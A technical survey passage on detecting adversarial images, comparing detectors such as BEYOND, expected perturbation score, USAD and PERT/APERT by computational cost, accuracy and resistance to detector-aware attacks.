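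Their measurements support this only for CPU memory. Activations normally take up GPU memory, and BEYOND used less than a third as much of that as their detector. CPU and GPU memory together came to 2.60 GB for BEYOND and 2.66 GB for their detector. The copies can hardly explain the 2 GB of CPU memory either, since 50 CIFAR-10 images at four bytes per colour value take up 0.6 MB. Software libraries or the way the program loads its data are more likely causes.

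At ImageNet size, the neighbours would take more memory, but still not much. In a ResNet-50, the largest set of activations for the original image and its 50 neighbours comes to about 163 megabytes.

In the same tests, BEYOND was far worse at detecting attacks than its developers had reported. Against PGD on a ResNet-18, its AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.96 in the 2024 paper. It caught 74% of attacked images, and 67% of the images it flagged had been attacked. If the test set held equal numbers of clean and attacked images, as in the paper's other tests, the FPR was about 36%.

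Kaul and colleagues found no public code, so they rebuilt BEYOND from the published description and trained their own second network. The low AUC could come from a fault in their reconstruction or from a weakness in the method itself. Their timing also comes from the rebuilt version. They left BEYOND out of their ImageNet tests because training a self-supervised network at that scale would have required too much computation, although BEYOND's developers had used a pretrained one from SimSiam's creators. Neither paper gives BEYOND's speed on ImageNet.

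### Attacks on both counts

An attacker who knows BEYOND has to fool the main classifier, make the second network give most of the neighbours the same wrong label, and keep the neighbours' representations close to that of the attacked image. He and colleagues combined these aims into one objective, averaging the last two over all the neighbours. The detector's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.82 when the attacker targeted the labels alone and 0.64 when the attacker gave equal weight to the representations.

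The BEYOND paper also used Orthogonal-PGD, an attack designed to test detectors. One version removes the part of each step that would undo progress against the classifier or the detector. The other, called selection, targets only one of the two at each step. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 5%. The last row comes from *A Few Large Shifts*.

| System | Orthogonal, budget 0.01 | Orthogonal, 8/255 | Selection, 0.01 | Selection, 8/255 |
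|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEYOND | 88.4% | 13.8% | 79.6% | 8.0% |
| BEYOND with adversarially trained classifier | 96.3% | 94.5% | 95.8% | 91.5% |
| Detector from *A Few Large Shifts* | 75.4% | 33.7% | not reported | not reported |

A budget of 8/255, about three times 0.01, was enough to defeat BEYOND on most images. Even with the thresholds loosened until half of all clean images were flagged, its robust accuracy against the orthogonal version of the attack at 8/255 was only 48.2%.

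Robust accuracy rose to 94.5% with an adversarially trained classifier, but this figure is probably too high. He and colleagues report that against AutoAttack, which ignores the detector, adding BEYOND to four such classifiers raised robust accuracy from 62.2–66.2% to 81.3–84.4%. An attacker who knows the detector can always use AutoAttack, so a good detector-aware attack should leave robust accuracy no higher than AutoAttack does.

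Part of the gap may arise because some researchers count only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, but this would raise the 84.4% to 91.5% at most. The two tests may also have used different classifiers or thresholds. The most likely explanation is that adversarial training helps a great deal and that Orthogonal-PGD was not the strongest attack on the combined system.

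### Conflicting gradients and the number of copies

He and colleagues attribute BEYOND's resistance to a conflict between the attacker's aims. They argue that the attacker needs a large change to the image to give the augmented copies a wrong label, because augmentation weakens the change, but a small one to keep the representations close together. Both outputs depend on the same network, so the gradients the attacker uses to alter each pixel partly cancel out.

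This argument has a gap, because the detector compares the copies with the attacked image, not with the clean original. A large change can therefore pass the representation check if it moves the image and its copies to the same place. Consistent with this, the attack in the experiments satisfied both aims and defeated the detector completely at budgets above 16/255.

Direct measurements of the conflict are also weak evidence. In the 2022 version, He and colleagues counted how often the two gradients cancelled. With an attack step of 0.01, the rate fell from 55.7% to 48.5% as the budget grew. Two unrelated gradients would cancel about half the time by chance, if cancelling means having opposite signs at a given pixel value, as their illustration suggests.

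Attacks can succeed even when the gradients for fooling the classifier and for evading detection strongly conflict. For one part of the detector in *A Few Large Shifts*, these gradients pointed in broadly opposite directions on 99.8% of 1,000 attacked images, but attacks that took the detector into account still reduced its robust accuracy to below 24%.

The conflict argument doesn't require many copies, since the two aims would clash in the same way with a single neighbour. He and colleagues found in their sweep at 8/255 that detector-aware attacks worked less well when BEYOND used fewer neighbours. They suggest that a small set is more varied and so harder to satisfy, while a large set contains similar copies that give the attacker more information about each kind of change.

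If that held generally, an operator could reduce computation and gain robustness together. But the attacker in the attack's formula averages over the same number of copies as the detector uses. An attacker facing five neighbours had only five to learn from, and averaging over so few may have guided the search badly.

A real attacker need not accept that handicap and could prepare the image using 50 augmented copies, or 500, before sending it to a detector that checks five. A wrong label that survives most of 50 varied crops and colour changes would usually survive five more of the same kinds. He and colleagues do not report trying this, so their sweep does not show whether using few neighbours makes BEYOND harder to evade.

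## Getting more from each copy: gradient directions, random subspaces and diffusion scores

BEYOND and the log-odds noise test take a simple measurement from each copy, such as a label or a change in the logits, and need dozens or hundreds of copies to make it reliable. Three other methods use different measurements. Gradient-direction detection makes one copy and checks the direction an attack on it would take. Random subspace analysis makes no copies and draws all its random samples from the results of a single forward pass. The expected perturbation score runs copies through a diffusion model, which detects very weak attacks but makes each pass require much more computation.

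### Comparing gradient directions

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*, start a small attack on every incoming image and measure its direction. The direction comes from a gradient, which shows how to shift each pixel value to increase the network's error for a given class. On a clean image, the direction barely changes after a slight random disturbance to the image, and it resembles the direction for similar clean images of the same class. Both kinds of agreement are weaker on an attacked image.

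The detector works as follows:

1. Classify the image and keep the K most probable classes.
2. Search a stored set of clean images for the one in the predicted class whose internal representation is closest to the image's.
3. Make one copy by randomly changing at most three pixels.
4. For each of the K classes, take a tiny FGSM step from the image, the copy and the clean neighbour. Run the results through the network and record how each representation moved.
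5. For each class, measure the angle between each pair of movements.
6. Pass the angles to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees (30 in this case).

Suppose an attacker has altered an image of a cat so that the network classifies it as a dog. The neighbour from step 2 is then an image of a real dog, and attacking that image moves the representation in a different direction from attacking the altered cat image.

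The average AUC over five attacks was 0.979 on CIFAR-10 and 0.986 on ImageNet, with two networks for each dataset. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, one that uses only the predicted labels and one that slightly warps the image. The ImageNet perturbation budget was 16/255, eight times the one Roth and colleagues used, and larger perturbations can be easier to detect.

For these averages, the researchers trained each detector on the same attack they tested it on. Training on FGSM alone usually made little difference, but it lowered the AUC against Carlini-Wagner from 0.910 to 0.837 on the ImageNet network DenseNet-121.

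Wu and colleagues also tested a detector that makes one noisy copy and measures how far the representation moves. The detector's AUC on ImageNet was between 0.50 and 0.69. One copy can therefore be enough if the detector takes the right measurements from it, although the gradient method also uses a clean neighbour and a trained classifier.

Using five copies instead of one raised the AUC against FGSM only slightly, from 0.996 to 0.997 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.995 to 0.997 on ImageNet. The AUC with one copy was already so close to 1 that there was little room for improvement, and the researchers did not repeat the test with an attack that is harder to detect.

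### What the O(K) count leaves out

Wu and colleagues write that their method has a computational complexity of O(K), compared with O(LN) for methods such as the log-odds test, where L is the number of transformations and N is the number of classes. This notation describes how computation grows but ignores constant factors, which change the comparison a great deal here.

The log-odds test needs no extra passes for extra classes. With 256 copies and 1,000 classes, the N in O(LN) accounts for 256,000 subtractions in total, while a single ResNet-50 pass takes about 4 billion operations. The gradient method needs a separate gradient for each class, and each gradient takes a backward pass, which works back through the network from the output to the pixels. A backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass if the program skips the gradients for the network's weights.

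The detector runs one forward pass each for the image, the copy and the neighbour. Each class adds three backward passes and three more forward passes, so the total for K classes is 3 + 6K passes. The table lists this count next to the AUC against FGSM.

| Classes (K) | Passes per image | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.941 | 0.982 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.975 | 0.992 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
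| 4 | 27 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 33 | 0.998 | 0.995 |

The researchers chose K = 4. The "single-copy" detector takes 27 passes, which is as much computation as BEYOND with 25 neighbours and about a tenth as much as 256 noisy copies. Each extra copy would add nine passes, which is a good reason to use only one.

Wu and colleagues give no running times. A GPU can process the three images and the K classes together, but the first forward passes, the backward passes and the second forward passes must run in order. Backward passes also need more memory, because the GPU has to keep every layer's activations until the backward pass has used them.

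The neighbour search, which O(K) also leaves out, takes little compute at this scale. The ImageNet reference set had 10,000 images, about ten per class, so the detector compares the image with only about ten others. An operator could cut the 27 passes to 18 by computing and storing the neighbours' gradient directions in advance. Covering every reference image and every class would mean 10 million directions, which would take about 20 million passes to compute and, with ResNet-50, roughly 80 gigabytes to store.

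### Many random samples from one forward pass

The method in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* (Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina, 2022) runs the classifier once, without altering the image. It takes the representation just before the final layer (512 numbers in the paper's ResNet-18). It also computes a prototype for each class by averaging the representations of some clean images of that class.

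The detector then multiplies the representation by a random matrix, which reduces it to 16 numbers, each a random weighted sum of the original 512. It multiplies the prototypes by the same matrix and finds the one nearest to the representation. It does this with M different matrices and flags the image if too few of the M nearest prototypes belong to the same class. If the nearest prototype is "dog" for seven of eight matrices and "cat" for the other, the agreement is 7/8.

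Applying each matrix takes 16 × 512 = 8,192 multiplications. Even 32 matrices need only about 0.05% of the computation in one ResNet-18 pass, so extra samples add almost no computation. The table shows how the AUC changed with M on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street.

| Matrices (M) | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | SVHN, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
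| 2 | 0.770 | 0.764 | 0.753 |
| 4 | 0.911 | 0.904 | 0.901 |
| 8 | 0.964 | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| 16 | 0.976 | 0.965 | 0.972 |
| 32 | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.977 |

The curve has the same shape as the one for noisy copies. With two matrices, the results can only agree or disagree, which leaves one useful threshold. Beyond eight matrices, the gains are small, but here an operator can still add more to get them.

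On ImageNet, the operator would have to project the 1,000 prototypes in advance. With a ResNet-50 and 32 matrices, projecting them again for every image would take about a billion multiplications, a quarter as many as a forward pass. Storing the projected prototypes takes about 2 megabytes and leaves almost no computation for each image, but it requires using the same matrices every time.

#### What the extra samples measure

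Random projection roughly preserves distances, and the error shrinks as more numbers are kept. A squared distance is typically off by about 35% with 16 numbers and about 12% with 128. An image keeps the same nearest prototype across many projections only if that prototype is clearly closer than the others. Keeping more numbers makes this test too easy to pass, because the distances change less between projections. On SVHN, the AUC against PGD was 0.957 with 16 numbers and 0.779 with 128.

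Using more matrices only makes the measured distances and angles between the image's representation and the prototypes more precise. It adds no information about how the image behaves under noise, since the network processes only the original. An attacked image whose representation is close to the wrong prototype will therefore look clean for any M.

In the main results, the subspace detector used eight matrices and reached AUCs of about 0.92 to 0.98 across six kinds of altered image and three networks on the two small datasets. The other detectors scored 0.30 to 0.79, but Drenkow and colleagues had modified them to work without attacked images and calibrated them on only 400 clean ones. With ten times as much data, one of these detectors reached 0.83 to 0.90 on CIFAR-10, while the subspace detector's scores hardly changed.

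The method did worse on the harder images of mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, where the AUC was between 0.74 and 0.87 even with 32 matrices. The researchers suspect that the prototypes need more than the 2,000 clean images they used. More matrices would probably not help much, since the curve had nearly levelled off by 32 on the small datasets.

It also did worse against targeted attacks, which are designed to produce a particular wrong class. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the AUC fell from 0.964 to 0.858 for PGD and from 0.955 to 0.517 for FGSM.

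### Scoring copies with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. To do this, it estimates how an image would have to change to become more typical of its training data. This change is given by the gradient of the log probability density, called the diffusion score. Attacked images should be less typical than clean ones, so their diffusion scores should differ.

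Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, found that one diffusion score is unreliable because it depends heavily on the amount of noise the model assumes. They average over many amounts instead. The expected perturbation score (EPS) of an image x is

S(x) = E[∇ log p_t(x)], with t drawn evenly from 0 to T

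where p_t is the distribution of images after t steps of added noise. In practice, the detector makes one copy at each step from 1 to T, runs each through the diffusion model and averages the outputs. The number of copies n therefore equals T, which was 20 for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet.

An image's EPS has as many values as the image, so the detector reduces it to one number, its average similarity to the EPSs of a set of clean images. The similarity of two EPSs, a and b, is exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), which is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A low average suggests an attack.

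A small network, trained on 10,000 clean images and 20,000 attacked with two versions of FGSM, improves this comparison. At the speed Zhang and colleagues report for ImageNet, computing the EPS of all 30,000 images would take about 20 hours on their GPU.

#### ImageNet results

With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the AUC on ImageNet rounded to 1.0000 against all 12 attacks on a ResNet-50. It stayed at 0.9998 or above for attacks made on a ResNet-101, which makes sense because the detector never uses the classifier. With a budget of 1/255, the AUC ranged from 0.955 to 0.9997.

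Each AUC comes from 500 clean and 500 attacked images, too few to measure a very low false positive rate. The repeated attacks also ran for only five steps.

The researchers tested simpler versions that use only the length, not the direction, of the diffusion score or the EPS. The table compares them with the full detector on ImageNet. The last column gives results for an L2 version of BIM.

| Detector | Passes | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 | BIM (L2), 4/255 |
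|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of one diffusion score | 1 | 0.535 | 0.897 | 0.676 |
| Length of the EPS | 50 | 0.615 | 0.998 | 0.717 |
| Full comparison of the EPS | 50 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Against PGD at 4/255, most of the improvement came with the 50 passes. Against the weaker PGD attack and BIM, most of it came from comparing directions with those of clean images, which adds no diffusion passes for the test image. The table has no row for a full comparison based on one well-chosen pass, so it doesn't show how many of the 50 passes the detector needs.

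#### Noise steps and time

Zhang and colleagues varied T on ImageNet against an L2 version of FGSM and timed the detector on an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU.

| Steps (T) | AUC, full size | Time per image | AUC, 128 by 128 pixels | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.566 | 0.27 s | 0.465 | 0.11 s |
| 10 | 0.691 | 0.50 s | 0.639 | 0.19 s |
| 20 | 0.992 | 0.99 s | 0.750 | 0.34 s |
| 50 | 1.000 | 2.37 s | 0.999 | 0.78 s |
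| 100 | 0.993 | 4.70 s | 0.939 | 1.52 s |

Changing T changes both the number of copies and the strength of the strongest noise. With the usual noise schedule for such models, the noise has a standard deviation of roughly 3 steps out of 255 at T = 5 and 22 at T = 50. The poor results for small T could therefore come from too few passes or from noise that was too weak.

The single-pass version gives a partial answer, because the number of passes stays fixed while the noise setting changes. Its AUC rose from 0.479 when the model assumed the noise of step 1 to 0.883 at step 20, then fell to 0.596 at step 100. The noise setting therefore has a large effect on its own, and five passes spread between steps 10 and 50 might do much better than the five weakest ones in the table.

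Zhang and colleagues also derive the effect of noise for images whose pixel values follow a normal distribution. An attack that shifts a pixel value by ε shifts its diffusion score by ε/v, where v is the variance of the noisy pixel values. The score's standard deviation is 1/√v, so the shift is ε/√v standard deviations, which shrinks as noise increases v. This helps explain why the AUC fell at T = 100. But under this model the smallest T would be best, which contradicts the rest of the table, so the model leaves out something important about real images or real diffusion models.

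The time grew almost linearly with T, by about 0.047 seconds per step. Each pass evidently kept the GPU busy, so batching could not keep the time down as it did for small traffic-sign images. One diffusion pass took longer than a full check by LiBRe, another detector, which took 0.029 seconds and had an AUC of 0.871 on the same attack.

At 2.37 seconds per image, the ImageNet validation set would take 33 hours and the training set 35 days. Checking a million images a day would require about 27 such GPUs. Shrinking the images to 128 by 128 pixels would cut the time by two thirds, with an AUC of 0.999. Reducing T to 20 at full size saves less time and loses more accuracy.

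### Cheaper successors

Zhang and colleagues suggest skipping noise steps, but they did not test this. Using every second step, for example, would halve the number of passes and keep the same range of noise.

*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) provides the closest evidence on cutting further, to a single diffusion score. Purification tries to clean an image before classification, usually by adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model. The paper uses the length of the EPS to decide how much noise each image needs, and in one CIFAR-10 test it replaces the EPS with a single score. Compared with ordinary purification, the single-score version raised accuracy on clean images by 3.1 and 1.0 percentage points for two purification methods, but lowered accuracy under attack by 0.8 and 2.5 points, respectively. The 0.8-point drop is within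 the variation between runs, but the 2.5-point drop is harder to explain that way. The paper attributes the loss to the single score's sensitivity to the noise level.

Purification has become much faster. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) uses distillation, which trains a model to do in one run what normally takes many. It is unclear whether distillation would preserve the small differences that a detector relies on.

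Other recent work reduces the number of passes by using a different network. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a detector built on a model that matches images to text. It runs the image and three slightly transformed versions through the model's image encoder, for a total of four passes. A single-pass version uses only the original image and omits the measurements of how stable the outputs are.

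*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, June 2026) presents a detector that shares some of the statistics behind EPS but is not a lower-compute version of it. The detector tests whether a batch of images as a whole differs from clean data, using two measurements of the classifier's internal representations. Variance discrepancy compares how widely the representations spread across the batch, and needs one pass per image. Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy compares how the representations of several noisy copies of each image vary.

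On CIFAR-10, USAD detected essentially every batch of ten images attacked with PGD at 4/255, with false alarms on 5% of clean batches. Its variance measurement did equally well alone, while the measurement that uses noisy copies detected only 49% of attacked batches, so the copies did not improve detection of this ordinary attack.

Testing images in batches suits a service that expects many attacks at once. When only 10 of the 50 images in a batch were attacked, USAD detected 35% of the batches. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, about 95% of batches of 50 contain none. A million images a day would fill 20,000 batches and produce about 1,000 false alarms, and an alarm doesn't show which image caused it.

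### Attacks designed for these detectors

Wu and colleagues attacked their own detector on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of a tenth of the pixel range. They designed the attack to fool the classifier and make all the gradient directions agree. The table gives the detector's AUC and the share of attacks that fooled the classifier at two learning rates, which set the size of each attack step.

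| Detector | Fooled classifier, rate 0.1 | AUC | Fooled classifier, rate 0.03 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One noisy copy, size of change | 79.4% | 0.530 | 78.0% | 0.531 |
| Gradient directions, K = 1 | 74.9% | 0.533 | 70.9% | 0.608 |
| Gradient directions, K = 4 | 53.5% | 0.641 | 60.3% | 0.625 |

The AUC fell from nearly 1 to little better than chance, although the attack also fooled the classifier less often. Using more classes helped more against this detector-aware attack than against ordinary attacks. Reducing K from 4 to 1 saves two thirds of the passes and lowers the AUC against FGSM by only 0.013, but the detector-aware attack then fools the classifier noticeably more often.

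A better attack might do more damage. The detector's FGSM steps use only the sign of each gradient value, and small changes to the image usually leave the signs unchanged. Gradients therefore give an attacker little guidance on how to change those steps. Attackers commonly get around this by replacing the sign with a smooth approximation, but the paper doesn't say whether the researchers tried it.

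Drenkow and colleagues did not test an attack that took the detector into account. They call their tests "white-box" because the attacker knew the classifier. They argue that the detector should be harder to evade because counting nearest prototypes gives an attacker no gradient to follow. But an attacker can ignore the count and use ordinary gradients to pull the image's representation towards the prototype of the wrong class. If that works, all the random matrices will give the same wrong label. The imitation attacks on the log-odds test succeeded in much the same way, and the weaker results against targeted attacks also suggest that this approach could work.

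Combining several measurements from one pass may help. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts*, which compares layers, uses two scores. Its robust accuracy against Orthogonal-PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 was 34% with both scores and about 17% with either one alone.

Zhang and colleagues tested EPS against a detector-aware version of PGD, only on CIFAR-10 and with a budget of 4/255. They added a term to the attack for evading the detector. Raising the term's weight from 0 to 1 lowered the AUC from 1.000 to 0.915, but it also lowered the share of attacks that fooled the classifier from 96% to 4%. Much smaller weights were enough to lower the AUC to about 0.93. An attacker would choose a weight in that range, but the paper doesn't give the success rates there, which matter most. Zhou and colleagues describe the method as vulnerable to attacks designed for diffusion models, citing earlier work rather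 than a test of their own.

They did attack USAD and its two parts with versions of PGD that also reduce the relevant measurement. The table gives the share of fully attacked batches that each detected on CIFAR-10.

| Measurement | 10 images, ordinary | 10 images, detector-aware | 50 images, detector-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, no copies | 100% | 18.6% | 61.4% |
| Covariance, noisy copies | 48.6% | 38.8% | 91.4% |
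| USAD, both | 100% | 81.8% | 100% |

The variance measurement lost most of its power once the attack targeted it, while the measurement based on noisy copies lost much less. The copies had looked unnecessary against ordinary PGD, so an operator who tested only ordinary attacks might drop them. That would save most of the passes but remove the part of the detector that held up better.

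## Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear: PERT, APERT and sequential tests

The detectors above make the same number of copies of every image, although for many images a few would be enough. If the classifier gives the first ten copies of a photograph the same label as the original, another forty are unlikely to change the result. Some detectors therefore check the labels as they arrive and stop once they have enough evidence. How much computation this saves depends on the stopping rule, and under a poor rule extra copies mostly produce extra false alarms.

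### PERT: an alarm at the first flip

*Efficient detection of adversarial images* (Yadav, Mundra and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector called PERT and an adaptive version called APERT. Both make their copies with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of images varies and ranks them from most variation to least. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 of these directions, called components, which is also the number of colour values in each image. The last components carry detail that people hardly notice, and earlier research had found that attacks make much of their change there.

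PERT works as follows:

1. Classify the image.
2. Make a copy by adding Gaussian noise to the image's last C components (usually 1,000).
3. Classify the copy. If its label differs from the original's, flag the image and stop.
4. Otherwise make another copy, up to a maximum of T. If none of them flips, pass the image.

An image with flip probability p raises an alarm with probability 1 − (1 − p)^T. The table applies this to the running example, in which p is 0.05 for clean images and 0.40 for adversarial ones.

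| Maximum copies (T) | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 92.2% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| 25 | 72.3% | over 99.9% |

PERT flags an image if even one copy flips, so more copies raise both its detection rate and its FPR. A detector that counts flips can raise its threshold as n grows, so extra copies can reduce both kinds of error. For PERT to keep the FPR at 1% with 25 copies, only about one in 2,500 copies of clean images can flip, so the noise has to be very weak.

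Yadav and colleagues tested PERT on CIFAR-10, using a classifier that Mądry and colleagues had published for a public robustness challenge. L-BFGS in the table is an early attack that searches for a small change to the image.

| T | FPR | TPR, FGSM | TPR, PGD | TPR, L-BFGS | TPR, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2% | 50.0% | 55.0% | 89.2% | 96.5% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 63.5% | 65.1% | 92.5% | 98.2% |
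| 25 | 1.9% | 75.3% | 75.1% | 95.0% | 100% |

The FPR rose from 1.2% with five copies to only 1.9% with 25, much more slowly than in the running example. It would have reached 5.9% if every clean image had the same flip probability, so most clean images must almost never flip, while a few flip readily. Attacked images also varied in how readily they flipped. The TPR against FGSM rose from 50% and levelled off near 75%, whereas with a single flip probability it would have reached 97%.

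These percentages are rough. Most of the FGSM figures match whole numbers of images out of 170, so their typical sampling error is almost four percentage points. The paper also lists a TPR of 69.4% against FGSM for the same setting as the 63.5% above.

PERT saves passes only on images it flags. It always uses all T copies of a clean image that it doesn't flag, and in most services nearly every image is clean.

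### Wald's sequential test

A better rule also stops early when an image looks clean. The statistician Abraham Wald developed such a rule, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. After each observation, the test computes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. It stops when the ratio reaches an upper or a lower threshold (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024, *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*).

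In the running example, a flip is 0.40/0.05 = 8 times as likely for an adversarial image as for a clean one, so each flip multiplies the ratio by 8. Each copy that keeps its label multiplies it by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. After z flips among k copies, the ratio is

8^z × 0.63^(k − z)

If α is the intended FPR and β the intended share of missed attacks, Wald's approximate thresholds are (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). With both errors at 1%, the detector flags an image when the likelihood ratio reaches 99 and passes it when the ratio falls to 1/99.

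Ten copies without a flip bring the ratio just below 1/99, so the image passes. With one flip, the image needs 16 copies in total to pass, and with two it needs 22. Three flips within the first six copies raise an alarm, as do four within the first twelve.

About 60% of clean images pass after exactly ten copies, and about 46% of adversarial images trigger an alarm within six. The table compares the averages with those of the smallest fixed test that keeps both error rates below 1%.

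| Test | Copies, clean | Copies, adversarial | FPR | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, flag at 5 flips | 25 | 25 | 0.72% | 0.95% |
| Sequential, exact count | 14.0 | 9.7 | 0.47% | 0.91% |
| Sequential, Wald's approximation | 13.5 | 8.1 | 1% | 1% |

Wald's approximation estimates the average number of copies a test needs by dividing the average net change in the logarithm of the ratio by its average change per copy. Both thresholds are 4.60 from the starting point, but 1% of runs end at the wrong one, which reduces the average net change to 4.50. For clean images, the logarithm falls by 0.333 per copy on average, so the test needs about 4.50/0.333 = 13.5 copies on average. For adversarial images, it rises by 0.556 per copy, which gives 8.1 copies.

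The exact averages are higher because the ratio moves in jumps. Two flips in a row bring it to 64, and a third takes it to 512, far past 99. Fischer and Ramdas call this overshoot. With overshoot, Wald's thresholds guarantee only that the two error rates sum to at most α + β, so either one may exceed its own target. Thresholds of 1/α and β keep both rates within their targets but require more copies. In the example, an image without flips would need 11 instead of 10. Fischer and Ramdas also adjust the ratio at each step so that it cannot overshoot. In their simulations, this kept both error rates within their targets and used fewer observations than Wald's approximate thresholds.

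The two averages from Wald's approximation are also lower bounds. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) gives Wald's lower bound for yes-or-no data, which implies that no test with both error rates at 1% can average fewer than 13.5 copies on clean images or 8.1 on adversarial ones. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with equal or smaller error rates has a lower average for either group than the sequential test. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (2025) proves a version of this for coin flips by plotting heads against tails on a grid and finding the best places to stop.

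On the ImageNet validation set, the sequential test in the example would make about 700,000 copies, compared with 1.25 million for the fixed test. About 7% of clean images would still be undecided after the fixed test's 25 copies and would need more, so a real detector also needs a maximum number of copies and a rule for images that reach it.

### APERT: learned thresholds

Yadav and colleagues designed APERT to use as few copies as possible while keeping false alarms and missed attacks within set limits. They turn the limits into penalties and minimise

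E[N] + λ₁ × FPR + λ₂ × (share of missed attacks)

where E[N] is the average number of copies and λ₁ and λ₂ are the penalties. Finding the best possible stopping rule for this objective is hard, so they use a rule with two thresholds, like Wald's, and learn the thresholds from training images.

The program learns the thresholds by stochastic approximation, which makes many small, noisy corrections. For each training image, it runs the detector twice, with the thresholds shifted slightly in opposite random directions, then moves them towards the version with the lower total of copies and penalties. The penalties change more slowly than the thresholds. Each false alarm raises λ₁, and each clean image that passes lowers it a little, until the FPR settles at its limit. λ₂ changes in the same way with missed attacks. Yadav and colleagues saw the values settle in practice but could not prove that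 they always would.

Like PERT, the detector flags an image as soon as one copy flips. It also flags an image if its score crosses the upper threshold, and passes it if the score crosses the lower threshold or if T copies have been used without a decision. The table compares APERT with PERT at T = 25. PERT used all 25 copies on every clean image it passed.

| Attack | PERT, TPR (FPR) | APERT, TPR (FPR) | APERT, copies per passed clean image |
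|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.1% (4.6%) | 98.1% (5.1%) | 2.4 |
| L-BFGS | 96.3% (4.9%) | 94.4% (5.2%) | 3.4 |
| FGSM | 79.3% (5.4%) | 87.6% (5.9%) | 3.0 |
| PGD | 84.0% (4.0%) | 84.5% (4.5%) | 3.0 |

On a half-clean, half-attacked test set, PERT used an average of 13.3 to 15.5 copies per image and APERT used 1.9 to 2.2. On a single processor core without a GPU, PERT took 4.1 to 4.8 seconds per image and APERT took 0.61 to 0.70 seconds. A detector based on Gaussian process regression, a statistical method for fitting curves to data, was faster, at 0.26 to 0.28 seconds, but detected attacks less well. If nearly all the images were clean, PERT would average about 24 copies per image, and APERT would need between a seventh and a tenth as many.

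Those savings are larger than Wald's test could deliver in the running example because of how APERT calculates its score. For each copy, the detector measures how far the network's output moved and divides that distance by the number of classes to get q. The score is the product of the q values divided by the product of the (1 − q) values. Yadav and colleagues point out that q is not a probability, so Wald's guarantees do not apply, even though the score looks like a likelihood ratio.

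If the network's outputs are probabilities over ten classes, as the paper describes them, the distance is at most √2 and q is at most 0.14. Each copy then multiplies the score by 0.165 or less, so the score can only fall, and an image can cross the upper threshold only on its first copy. This nearly matches the measurements, in which APERT flagged attacked images after an average of 1.0 to 1.2 copies with the flip rule switched off. The averages above 1 suggest that the program differs slightly from the formula.

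APERT therefore hardly accumulates evidence. It checks how far the first copy moved the output, checks for flips in the next two or three copies, and then passes the image. Both checks contribute, since without the flip rule the TPR fell to between 65% and 84% at similar false positive rates. APERT may still be a good detector for the computation it uses, but a fairer test of the stopping rule would compare APERT with PERT limited to three copies and given stronger noise. The paper's comparisons of computation include PERT only with T = 25.

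The thresholds also depend on the attacked images used in training. In the table, the average number of copies for clean images differs between attacks, which suggests that the researchers trained APERT separately for each attack. An operator who does not know which attack to expect would have to choose a single pair of thresholds.

### Sequential tests on altered networks

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, change the network instead of the image. They borrowed the idea from software engineers, who make small changes to a program to see whether their tests detect them. One of their methods reverses the sign of the weights of a few randomly chosen neurons (a network's basic units). They keep an altered network only if it retains at least 90% of the original's accuracy. A flip here means that an altered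 network gives the image a different label than the original does.

On CIFAR-10, with 0.5% of the neurons reversed, correctly labelled clean images changed label in an average of 5% of the altered networks. For adversarial images, the average ranged from 22% to 48% depending on the attack. Wang and colleagues applied Wald's test to these label changes, with both error rates set to 5%. The table shows the results for four ways of altering the network, with the number of networks averaged over adversarial images.

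| Alteration | TPR | FPR | Altered networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse neurons | 90.6% | 26.0% | 86.1 |
| Add noise to weights | 85.5% | 20.7% | 121.7 |
| Shuffle weights | 74.8% | 18.4% | 176.2 |
| Swap neurons | 56.6% | 15.4% | 303 |

The flip rates are close to those in the running example. With both error rates at 5%, Wald's approximation for 0.05 against 0.40 gives averages of only 8 copies for clean images and 5 for adversarial ones. This detector needs far more because the two flip rates it compares are close together. Its threshold is about 6%, near the average for clean images, and the test has to distinguish rates above 6.6% from rates below 5.4%. Under these settings, a clean image cannot pass until at least 233 networks have agreed on its label. The figure of 86.1 networks for attacked images therefore understates the number usually needed, and Wang and colleagues note that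 clean images take longer.

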